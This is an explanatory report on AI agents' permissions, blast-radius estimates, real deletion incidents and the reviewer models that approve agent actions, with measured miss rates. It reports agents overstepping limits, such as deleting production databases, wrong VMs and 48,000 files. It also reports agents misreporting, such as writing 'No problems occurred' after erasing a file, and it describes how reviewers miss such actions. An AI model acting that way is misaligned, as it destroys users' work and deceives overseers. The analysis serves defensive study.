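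| The agent sends stablecoins to the wrong party | The user, because there is no card issuer to reverse the payment |

A signed mandate can help either side in a dispute. If the user allowed up to $100 and the agent spent $300, the mandate shows that someone should have declined the payment. If the agent spent $95 on the wrong shoes, the mandate shows that the user agreed to a purchase of that size.

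Card networks also have rules that move the cost of fraud from the merchant to the card's issuer when the customer has proved their identity. Cybersource says its passkey service, which was in a pilot phase, makes a payment eligible for this shift. The shift determines which company pays for fraud, so it doesn't help a user whose agent bought the wrong laptop.

Under OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, the merchant remains the seller and handles refunds and disputed charges, according to the protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec*. For most mistaken orders, the merchant's return policy will therefore matter more than the payment system. EU consumers can return most online purchases within 14 days, with exceptions such as perishable food and many tickets.

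### What a repeated error costs

Suppose an agent has to reorder printer paper for $40. It misreads the confirmation page, concludes that the order failed and tries again every ten minutes for eight hours before anyone notices. Every order is within the user's limit of $50 per purchase. The table shows the effect of adding one more limit.

| Limit added to $50 per purchase | Orders | Total spent |
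|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | $1,920 |
| One approved shop | 48 | $1,920 |
| Permission expires after one hour | 6 | $240 |
| $200 a day | 5 | $200 |
| $200 in total | 5 | $200 |
| Wallet holding $150, with no automatic top-up | 3 | $120 |
| One order a day | 1 | $40 |

A limit per purchase or a list of approved shops restricts each order but not how many the agent places. To keep an agent from repeating an error indefinitely, a limit has to cover total spending, the number of orders or the time during which the agent can buy. A one-time token also works, as long as the agent can't get another one without the user.

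A daily cap limits only each day's loss. If an error continues for three days, a $200 daily cap allows a loss of $600, while a total budget of $200 still limits the loss to $200. If the cap resets at midnight, an error that runs from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. can lose $400. Caps for each payee have a similar gap, because an agent that tries three shops can spend three times the cap. The payment company Dakota therefore has separate caps for each payee and for the agent as a whole, and it counts payments the agent has scheduled but not yet made.

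A limit on total spending is harder to enforce than a limit on each purchase because it requires a reliable record of earlier orders. AP2 defines two such limits, a budget and a maximum number of purchases. Farigate, a small company whose software checks AP2 mandates, records both but doesn't yet enforce them. AP2 also forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected. That rule relies on the agent to follow it, and in this example the agent has failed, so the rule offers little protection unless a payment company also checks for repeats.

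AP2 defines the limit per purchase as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50, which looks like dollars. A developer who confuses the units could set a limit 100 times too high.

A user can test a total spending limit before relying on it by setting it to $10, having the agent place two $6 orders for something returnable, and checking that the payment company declines the second. If the agent itself refuses to place the second order, the test hasn't shown that anything else would stop it from overspending.

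## How much damage one mistaken action can do

A user who sets a spending limit knows the most money an agent can lose. Most other permissions don't state a maximum loss, so the person granting them has to estimate the blast radius, which is how much damage one mistaken action could do.

### Estimating a blast radius

The estimate starts from a list of the credentials and writable folders within the agent's reach.

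1. For each entry, write down the worst thing one command could do with it, such as deleting a database or sending its contents to a stranger. Leave out how likely the agent is to do this, because likelihood enters the calculation later.
2. Put a cost on that outcome. Count the hours needed to rebuild what is gone, the business lost in the meantime and the harm to other people, such as customers whose private records have leaked.
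3. Subtract what the team could restore, but only from copies that the agent can't delete and that somebody has successfully restored before.
4. Add up the entries that a single mistake could damage together. If the agent holds the passwords to two databases, one script can delete both.

An agent's blast radius, measured in money, is the most that one mistaken action could cost. Suppose a company takes bookings online, its coding agent can write to the live customer database, and no backup would survive if the agent deleted it. Using invented figures, the deletion would cost the company $500,000: three days of lost sales at $60,000 a day, 4,000 hours of staff time at $50 an hour to rebuild records, and $120,000 in compensation to customers. If the agent could reach only a project folder and a test database, rebuilding them would take 100 hours and cost $5,000.

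The figures will be rough, but an estimate that is off by a factor of two is still accurate enough to tell a $5,000 problem from a $500,000 one.

### What widens it

A small slip can cause a large loss if the agent can reach many systems. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that tried to delete a file named `~`. The shell reads an unquoted `~` as the user's home folder, so the agent deleted it. If the agent could have written only to the project, the same slip would have caused an error message.

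The loss also depends on how much happens before anyone notices. Some commands finish before a person can react, while other errors build up slowly. If a company keeps backups for 14 days and notices 20 days after an agent began corrupting its records, every backup contains corrupted records. Agents often don't report their own errors. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

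The effect of running agents in parallel depends on what they share. If ten agents have the same database password, the worst case is still the loss of that one database, or $500,000. But they take ten times as many actions in a day, so a harmful one is likely to come sooner. If each agent instead manages a different customer's database, one bad instruction sent to all ten could destroy all ten databases, and the worst case rises to $5 million.

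Backups limit the harm only if the agent can't damage them too. PocketOS lost access to its backups along with its database because one token could delete both. Many developers rely on Git's record of earlier versions, but Git keeps that record in an ordinary folder inside the project. As Zhong and colleagues point out, an agent that can write to the project can also delete the record.

A shared model can repeat one error for many users. In July 2026, several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files. *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* ("Danger! GPT-5.6 deletes files by itself, and an AI startup's boss loses a whole Mac"; 鹭羽, 2026) describes two cases. The founder Matt Shumer lost almost everything on a Mac. The developer Bruno Lemos asked for a small set of test data to use locally. After running its tests, the model began a clean-up that deleted the production database,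 which Lemos had backed up by hand an hour earlier.

OpenAI had seen similar behaviour in an internal incident before the release. A user asked the model to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The model couldn't find them and deleted 5, 6 and 7 instead, possibly destroying unsaved work on one of them. OpenAI explained that the model interpreted instructions too loosely and tended to treat an action as permitted unless the user had clearly forbidden it.

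According to Jucan (2026), in *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor* ("OpenAI admits that its new model sometimes deletes users' files by mistake"), OpenAI confirmed the deletions but described them as rare. It found that they usually required several conditions at once, including that the user had given Codex full access. How much each user could lose therefore depended on their own settings, and a default of full access would expose every user to the greater loss.

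### A worked example

The booking company can combine its two estimates with the chance that a reviewer stops a harmful action:

expected loss = harmful actions proposed × (1 − catch rate) × cost if one runs

The calculation makes these assumptions:

- The agent takes 10,000 actions, and exactly one of them is harmful. This rate is invented.
- If the harmful action runs, it destroys everything within reach, and the company recovers nothing.
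- The reviewer sees the harmful action, so no saved rule lets it through first.
- A person catches 13.6% of harmful actions and a model reviewer catches 89%, as they did with the obviously dangerous commands in Anthropic's study.
- No sandbox, deletion delay or other safeguard stops the action.
- Reviewing takes no time, and blocking a harmless action costs nothing.

| Who reviews the actions | Expected loss with $500,000 within reach | Expected loss with $5,000 within reach |
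|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $500,000 | $5,000 |
| A person who catches 13.6% | $432,000 | $4,320 |
| A model reviewer that catches 89% | $55,000 | $550 |

Removing the approval prompts raises the expected loss by about 16%. The increase is about 5% if the person catches only 5% of mistaken actions, as the testers did late in a session. If nobody reads the prompts, removing them adds no expected loss, because the risk was already there.

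Even so, 16% can amount to a lot of money. At the rate Kiro used to ask for permission, 10,000 actions would produce 1,580 prompts. Reading each one for 16.3 seconds, the median in the study by Hossain and colleagues, would take about seven hours. If the agent can reach $500,000, those seven hours reduce the expected loss by $68,000, which is well worth the time. The reduction is only $680 if the agent can reach $5,000. A team should therefore narrow the agent's access, or find a better reviewer, before it removes prompts that people still partly read.

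Narrowing the agent's access reduces expected loss the most in this example. With $5,000 within reach, the expected loss is $4,320 even with the human reviewer, who is weaker than the model reviewer. That is less than a tenth of the expected loss with the model reviewer and $500,000 within reach. A reviewer would have to catch 99.1% of harmful actions to achieve the same result without narrowing access. Cutting the amount within reach from $500,000 to about $64,000 reduces expected loss as much as replacing the human reviewer with the model.

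For some jobs, a company can't narrow an agent's permissions much. An agent that maintains the live database has to be able to change it, so the company would need to rely more on review and on backups the agent can't alter or delete.

The harm rate is the least certain input. If the agent proposed ten harmful actions instead of one and each did separate damage, every figure in the table would be ten times larger, but the ranking of the options would stay the same. The table is therefore much more useful for comparing options than for setting a budget.

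#### Why the average hides the worst case

With the model reviewer, the company in the example has an 89% chance of losing nothing and an 11% chance of losing $500,000. The expected loss of $55,000 is an average of these two outcomes, and the company never loses that amount. If it has $200,000 in the bank, it has an 11% chance of bankruptcy.

Suppose another company's agent makes eleven uncaught mistakes that each cost $5,000. Its loss is also $55,000, but it can pay that out of the same $200,000 and carry on. The two companies have the same expected loss, but only the first is at risk of closing.

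Repetition makes the rare outcome more likely. If the booking company runs twelve batches of 10,000 actions in a year, each with one harmful proposal, the chance that at least one gets past the model reviewer is 1 − 0.89¹², or about 75%. The company therefore also needs to know whether it could survive the largest single loss. If it couldn't, narrower access or an independent backup would make that loss smaller, whereas a better catch rate would only make it less likely in any given month.

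### The study of 290 public reports

Zhong and colleagues published the largest collection of real cases at SOSP 2026, an operating systems conference. Of the 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

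The researchers sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which someone demonstrated an attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They labelled the first 100 by hand to define the categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100 and reviewed the rest.

The figures on harm cover the 207 incidents and exploits, minus any where the relevant fact was unknown:

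| Question | Findings |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Wrote to files 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where was the harm? | Outside the project in 42%: system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets 13% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, only partly 17%, not at all 23% |

In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, then, the user couldn't fully recover.

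The 42% supports the advice to confine an agent to its project, but most of the harm happened inside the project, where the agent normally needs to write. A sandbox around the project folder would not have protected those files, so they need a copy somewhere else.

The researchers looked for causes in all 290 reports, and a report could have more than one cause. The model contributed to 168 reports and the harness to 218. Auto-approval was a factor in 80 and uninformative prompts in 31. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

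#### Why the reports can't give a rate

Calculating an incident rate requires a count of all sessions, including those where nothing went wrong. The collection contains 158 confirmed incidents over about two years. That would be one reported incident in about 63,000 sessions if agents ran 10 million sessions in that time, or one in 63 million if they ran 10 billion. Both session counts are made up, and we can't tell from the reports which is closer to the real number.

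The number of incidents is also uncertain, and almost certainly too low, because most people who lose a file probably never write about it and some don't know they have lost anything. Those who do write are more likely to have lost something important, so the 40% may overstate how often accidents are permanent.

The same problem affects comparisons between products and settings. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Cursor in 37, but the difference could reflect how many people use each product or where those users complain.

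Auto-approval appears in 28% of the reports, and Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. These figures can't be used to estimate how much risk auto-approval adds, and their similarity doesn't show that it adds little. They cover different products and periods, the reports include weaknesses that never harmed anyone, and people may choose auto-approval for safer work.

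### Three cases and the permission behind each

#### The television series

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second series of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start on 22 November. According to unnamed sources cited in Gil's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (2026), the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to its server. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) cites *Aftonbladet*'s figure of hundreds of days of lost work.

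The broadcaster, TV4, says its investigation found that human error was the cause and that AI was not involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The case therefore doesn't belong in a count of AI accidents unless better evidence appears.

On either account, the loss required permission to delete the finished edit from the server. A backup should have limited the damage, but it failed. The raw footage survived, so the company could edit the series again, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027. Restricting who and what can delete finished work would protect it from agents and careless people.

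#### The 48,000 files

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. Antipov (2026) gives the developer's explanation in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("'I broke something': Claude confessed after deleting 48,000 files"). The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first.

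The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The agent's script followed them into the live project and deleted files there. The log recorded 55,550 deleted files, only 7,332 of which belonged to the mirror. The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message, but the script had already finished.

The loss was so large because the agent could delete anything in the live project, including the Git history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the file history was unrecoverable. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, and the Reddit post is no longer available.

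A permission prompt might not have helped. It would have shown a script for deleting an old mirror, which was part of the job, and a reader would have had to know about the junctions to see the danger. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run on native Windows, and a sandbox that let the agent write to the project would have allowed the deletions anyway. A backup on a server the agent couldn't write to would have preserved everything up to the last upload.

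#### The computing pods

The third case was a near miss at Anthropic. During a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods, small groups of programs that run together on a cluster of computers. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. Anthropic says auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

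Anthropic doesn't say what the agent had been asked to do or which credential it held. If the commands would have worked, the agent must have had permission to stop and delete other people's jobs throughout the cluster. Permission to manage only the jobs it had started would have limited the damage to those jobs. Because the reviewer acted first, the cluster might have refused some of the commands had they reached it.

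The cost would have depended mainly on how recently the jobs had saved their progress. If they were using 500 GPUs at $3 an hour each, repeating four hours of unsaved work would cost $6,000. Repeating a week of unsaved work would cost $252,000, not counting the delay to the research.

Anthropic told this story to promote auto mode and had no reason to publish cases its reviewer missed. So the incident is good evidence that an agent can propose an action on this scale, but it shows little about how often a reviewer would stop one.

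### From accidents to catastrophe

So far, people have lost files and working days to these accidents. A catastrophe would be harm too large for ordinary recovery to handle, such as hospitals, power networks or payment systems failing in many places at once. For wide permissions to lead to that, agents would have to gain access to such systems, and the safeguards there would have to fail together.

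#### The case for

Part of the argument is that people keep their habits when the stakes rise. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, saw the deletion of the company's database as part of a pattern, warning "We are not the first" (quoted by Hughes-Castleberry in *'I violated every principle I was given'*). Crane was writing about lost databases rather than disasters, but that loss was caused by a forgotten credential and a token with more power than its owner realised, and both could occur just as easily in a hospital or a power company.

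The loss of practice that Mitchell and colleagues describe could also make accidents harder to contain, because operators who could once have run a payment system by hand may no longer be able to if an agent breaks it. In Illumio's survey, at least a quarter of respondents already permitted autonomous AI actions in production, although most production systems are not critical to safety.

Correlated errors strengthen the argument. Suppose 1,000 organisations each have a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year. If their accidents are independent, about ten will have one, and a year with more than 25 is extremely unlikely. If all 1,000 depend on the same model and share the same flaw, there is a 99% chance that none has an accident and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average is ten accidents in both cases, but only the second could overwhelm the people who have to repair the damage.

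In July 2024 a faulty update to non-AI software from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. The update did so much damage because the same program ran with deep access on all of them. An AI agent with similar access and the same default settings on many machines would have the same weakness.

#### The case against

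Critical systems usually have several safeguards, so an accident becomes a catastrophe only if all of them fail. If two independent safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten, together they miss one in a hundred. SmarterX, a company that teaches businesses about AI, reports that the software developer Simon Willison similarly concluded that the important failures in the PocketOS incident were in the infrastructure, not the model. If so, ordinary engineering can fix them even if models still make mistakes.

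The safeguards have to be independent, though. In the PocketOS case, the agent broke both Cursor's safety rules and the company's own. Both were instructions to the same model, so whatever led it to ignore one could easily lead it to ignore the other. A deletion delay at the hosting company would have worked regardless of what the model did.

The second objection is that the damage can often be undone. Railway got PocketOS's data back, and Zhong and colleagues found that users could recover everything in 60% of the cases with a known outcome, though sometimes with a lot of work. Most of the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed were working again within days or weeks. But no backup can reverse some kinds of harm, such as a delay in a patient's treatment or a leak of medical records.

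People may also restrict access more tightly where mistakes would do more damage. Even while making auto mode the default, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. But an inattentive reviewer adds little protection, and few developers use their settings files to enforce the limits that practitioners describe in surveys. Tighter access is a strong objection only if the operator has removed the agent's ability to do the damage.

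#### How far the accidents support the argument

The accidents are good evidence that an ordinary mistake can destroy whatever the agent's access allows, faster than a person can respond. They are much weaker evidence that separate safeguards at many critical organisations would fail at the same time. The GPT-5.6 deletions are the closest example, because one model's tendency harmed several users, but those users lost their data separately and some had backups.

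There also seems to be no public count of the hospitals, utilities or banks where an agent can change a critical system without approval. Without one, nobody can credibly estimate the probability of such a catastrophe. An operator can still check whether the argument applies to its own systems by asking if a single credential, model or automatic update could disable both the main system and its fallback. If so, the operator should separate the two before giving an agent access to either.

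## Using a second AI model to approve actions

In the booking company's example, replacing an inattentive person with a model reviewer cut the expected loss from $432,000 to $55,000. That calculation used the 89% catch rate from Anthropic's test with obviously dangerous commands. How well a reviewer protects a user depends on which actions reach it, what information it has and how it interprets the user's instructions.

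### How auto mode decides

When an agent proposes an action in Claude Code's auto mode, the harness goes through these steps, as Anthropic documents:

1. It applies the user's own rules, setting aside broad ones such as `Bash(python*)`.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, apart from certain protected files. Anthropic's reasoning is that the user can review these edits later through version control.
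3. It sends almost everything else to a second model. A fast filter answers yes or no without giving reasons, under instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the action, the model examines the same information again and reasons through the decision before answering.
5. If the slower check also goes against the action, the harness refuses to run it and the agent looks for a safer way. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again.

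Approving one of those prompts turns auto mode back on. A single click can therefore run an action that the reviewer has blocked three times, and the user may be used to approving everything. But these prompts appear much less often than in Manual mode, so the user may pay more attention to them.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the reviewer to a bad decision. It also removes the output of tools, because a file or web page may contain hostile instructions. As a result, if an agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't check whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up.

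When Anthropic also gave the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool output, the reviewer got worse at catching overreach, meaning actions beyond what the user asked for or authorised. A reviewer that received only the tool calls missed the least overreach, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

By default, the reviewer blocks actions such as production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and force-pushing, which overwrites the history of a shared repository. When a command such as `git reset --hard` could discard unsaved work, the harness first checks whether there is any and gives the reviewer the result, since a person would need that information to judge the command.

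### How Codex and Kiro differ

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Kiro Approve for me |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reaches the reviewer | Most shell commands and network requests | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and some app actions | Actions that no user rule covers |
| Possible decisions | Allow or block | Allow or block | Allow, block or ask the user |
| After repeated blocks | Prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The turn stops after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews | Prompts return after 3 steps in a row with a blocked action |

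Auto-review checks only actions that would reach outside the sandbox, so the reviewer has far fewer decisions to make. But if an agent deletes the wrong file inside its workspace, the reviewer never receives the command, and the user needs a copy elsewhere to recover the file.

According to OpenAI, the reviewer in Codex receives the tool output and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up with read-only commands, but rarely does. It could check who owns job "abc123", but it also has to read the agent's argument for cancelling it. When the reviewer denies a request, the user can approve one retry of that exact action. The reviewer then checks the retry and can still refuse it.

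Kiro's reviewer can pass a decision to the user when it is unsure. Giri and Raina report that in one week of use inside Amazon, permission rules settled about 70% of actions and the reviewer examined the rest. Of those, it handled roughly 97% without prompting the user, sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. For every 10,000 actions, that comes to about 60 prompts from the reviewer, plus any that the user's own rules require. Kiro's earlier rate would have produced 1,580. The two samples may cover different users and tasks, but a drop this large probably reflects a real reduction in interruptions. Giri and Raina don't report how often the reviewer allows something harmful.

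### The published error rates

A reviewer's false block rate is the share of harmless actions it stops, and its miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. In March 2026, Anthropic published both for auto mode:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreach missed, among 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
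| Data leaks missed, among 1,000 generated cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check examines only the actions that the filter flagged, so it can release some of them but can't catch a dangerous action that the filter allowed. Adding it can therefore raise the miss rate but not lower it. Anthropic accepted this in exchange for blocking far fewer harmless actions. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 actions are dangerous. The filter alone would block nearly all 5, along with about 85 harmless actions, while the two stages together would block about 4 dangerous actions and 4 harmless ones. Many users would probably switch off a reviewer that blocked 85 harmless actions to stop 5 dangerous ones.

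The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for someone deciding whether to rely on auto mode, because it comes from agents' real mistakes. But it is imprecise, because it is based on about 9 misses in only 52 cases. That result is compatible with any true miss rate from roughly 9% to 30%. A sample of 52 would have about a 4% chance of containing 9 or more misses if the true rate were 9%, and about a 3% chance of containing 9 or fewer if it were 30%.

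Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. This leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, and the reviewer may be worse at catching those too.

The March figures are for an older version of the reviewer, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5, and Anthropic has since given the reviewer more rules and context. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a new miss rate for real overreach.

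Trębacz and colleagues report April figures for OpenAI's Auto-review, which approved 99.1% of the requests to leave the sandbox that users inside OpenAI had approved. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer instead of prompting the user, and it denied 7. The agent found a safer alternative in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3.

The 99.1% figure measures convenience more than safety, because a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. It also rests on the assumption that the users' approvals were correct, but some of those users may not have read the requests.

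In a separate test, Auto-review stopped 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. Its miss rate of 9.7% is lower than Anthropic's 17%, but the two tests don't show that Codex has the better reviewer. Anthropic used 52 real cases, while OpenAI generated its cases because its own traffic contained too few dangerous ones. Even if the cases had been alike, 9.7% would fall within the range for auto mode.

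### Why a reviewer allows an action it recognises as dangerous

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

Suppose a user says, "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent decides to force-push. The reviewer identifies that force-pushing can destroy other people's work, but treats the request as permission even though the user never mentioned overwriting anything. It can make a similar error when the user approved something comparable earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

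Anthropic's documentation now sets a stricter standard for consent. To lift a block, the user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch for a force-push, so "You can force-push" isn't enough. An approval covers only one action unless the user clearly says otherwise. These rules directly address the typical miss, but a model still has to apply them, and we can't tell how much they help without a new miss rate.

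*Ajar: Measuring Open Privilege in Agent Defenses* (2026) tested several systems for restricting agents and found that auto mode allowed every call presented to it when the instruction came in the user's own message. A reviewer has to let users do risky things on purpose, or it would be useless for much real work, but this means it offers less protection to a user who asks for the wrong thing.

Users can reduce both kinds of error by stating limits in their requests. "Delete my local branches that are already merged, and leave the remote ones alone" gives the reviewer specific limits to check the agent's command against. With "clean up old branches", the reviewer has to infer which branches the user meant.

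### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a preview for its Team plan and made it generally available on 10 July. On 7 August, it announced that new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through cloud providers still had to turn it on, but Anthropic planned to change their default too, after giving administrators time to review it.

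In an update on 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again for Pro, Max and Team. The change extended the setting beyond Claude Code, but the safety data Anthropic published with the August announcement covers only that coding tool.

| Where the agent runs | Starting mode now |
|---|---|
| Claude Code in a terminal or VS Code, from version 2.1.283 | Auto mode on every plan and provider, including Enterprise |
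| The same, in an organisation with Anthropic's configuration for US health records | Manual |
| Non-interactive Claude Code runs, from version 2.1.302 | Manual, with unapproved actions refused |
| Most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team | Auto mode, under the late-October rollout |
| Claude apps on Enterprise | No announced switch; Anthropic promised to email administrators first |

The last row is uncertain. Anthropic's *Release notes* contain no entry up to 12 November for an Enterprise switch in the apps, but they don't list the October change for the other plans either. An administrator should check the organisation's own settings.

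These are only starting modes. Users who had already chosen a different default keep it, though Claude Code may show them a single prompt offering to change it. Administrators can choose a starting mode for the whole organisation or turn auto mode off.

Anthropic is also making a reviewer the default for agents that developers build on its platform. Since 4 November, the set-up tool in Claude Code has applied a policy called "Judge risky actions" to a new agent's built-in tools unless the developer chooses otherwise, according to Anthropic's changelog.

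A default reviewer also needs a safe fallback for when it fails to answer. If Anthropic's server is supposed to check an action but returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action. A reviewer fault can therefore stop the work, which is inconvenient but safer than letting every action through.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic's main evidence from real use is a comparison of sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 means something like deleting rows from a production database.

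Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic says the gap held at every level of severity it tested. This would be strong evidence in favour of the reviewer if the reviewer caused the difference, but there are three other possible explanations.

Users could choose between auto mode and manual approval at the time, and some deliberately return to manual approval for work on production systems. An agent is most able to cause production-level harm in those sessions, so manual approval would look worse even if both modes were equally safe. The comparison could also be biased against auto mode, because people may give it longer tasks with more chances for something to go wrong.

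The percentages also leave out every session that Anthropic's systems didn't flag. Auto mode's apparent advantage would disappear if its sessions were about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual sessions. That could happen if the systems often flagged sessions in which the reviewer had already blocked the dangerous action. Anthropic doesn't give the real counts, but suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. The published percentages would then give about 6 harmful manual sessions and 7 harmful auto mode sessions.

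The third problem is that the grading model may make the same mistake as the reviewer. Auto mode typically fails by assuming the user agreed to more than they did. If the grading model does the same, it will count some of auto mode's misses as harm the user requested and leave them out of the 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't report checking the grades against human judgement.

The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer than typical manual approval, but it is weak evidence on its own. A much better test would randomly assign users to a starting mode and grade a random sample of all their sessions. Anthropic could have done this while introducing the new default in stages.

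### What independent tests found

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reported a much less favourable result. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests with a clear purpose but an unclear scope, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". Each request asks the agent to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. For each one, the researchers decided in advance which items the user had authorised the agent to change.

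Running the requests through Claude Code in auto mode produced 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected something the user hadn't authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of those, a miss rate of 81.0%.

| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the reviewer examined | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
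| The 93 file edits that skipped the reviewer | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

Many of the misses occurred because auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it edited `objects.json`, the project file that recorded them. The edit had the same effect as the command, but the reviewer never received it. The benchmark probably exaggerates this problem, because changing a project file doesn't normally delete anything from cloud storage. The problem is more realistic in projects whose files define live servers or databases, so teams working on those projects shouldn't assume that auto mode reviews every consequential action.

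The results for actions that did reach the reviewer are harder to dismiss. Anthropic says auto mode should block a mass deletion when the request is as vague as "clean up old branches". In AmPermBench, the reviewer allowed 17 of 22 unauthorised branch deletions, all made with ordinary commands it could examine. It tended to block commands with many targets and allow those that named one specific but wrong target. To recognise that the target was wrong, it needed information about who owned the branch, which was in the tool output it didn't receive.

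Ji and colleagues explain that their 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised items side by side, while Anthropic tested mistakes from ordinary work. A user who gives precise instructions should expect a rate closer to 17%, and one who often asks an agent to tidy up shared systems may see a rate closer to 81%. The study also covers only one model, and the reviewer has changed since April. Another model judged whether each action was safe, but a person who checked 50 samples agreed with it on 44.

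A later test points to the same lack of information. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 682 coding tasks in which carelessly carrying out the request causes harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks under auto mode, compared with 19.7% without a reviewer. In another 102 tasks, the danger was hidden inside a program the user had asked the agent to run. Harm occurred in 64 of these under auto mode and 73 without a reviewer, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

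The study by Wu and colleagues is better evidence about judging commands by their text than about the error rates of Claude Code as Anthropic ships it. The researchers used a different model as the agent and replaced auto mode's reviewing model with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The runs without a reviewer also seem to have used a different harness.

Its most useful comparison is with Caper, a system the researchers built. Caper first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network connection, gives the reviewer a short report of what changed, and then keeps or discards the result. In one case, the user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`. Auto mode allowed the command, which also deleted three tables. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, so the reviewer blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and completed the migration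 without losing the tables.

Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's reviewer with Caper inside Claude Code, keeping the same agent and reviewing model. The share of the 102 hidden-danger tasks that resulted in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Stricter judgement alone would not have achieved this, because without Caper's report the reviewer blocked 61.8% of harmless commands that looked identical to the dangerous ones. With the report, it blocked 1.0%. Caper can't undo effects outside the copy, such as an email or a change to a remote database, so it would help least with some of the most consequential actions.

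Anthropic reports that none of 720 deliberate attacks succeeded in one test it commissioned, and that the miss rate for deliberate attacks was 7% in another. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) reports that an outside researcher's attacks succeeded in three or four of every five runs. The developer Simon Willison would like to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem but wants more independent confirmation (Willison, 2026).

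### Average clickers and careful reviewers

Anthropic justifies the new default by comparing auto mode with a typical user. Testers in its controlled study caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so even a reviewer with a miss rate much higher than 17% would be an improvement. The case is stronger for people who used bypass mode, because they had no reviewer.

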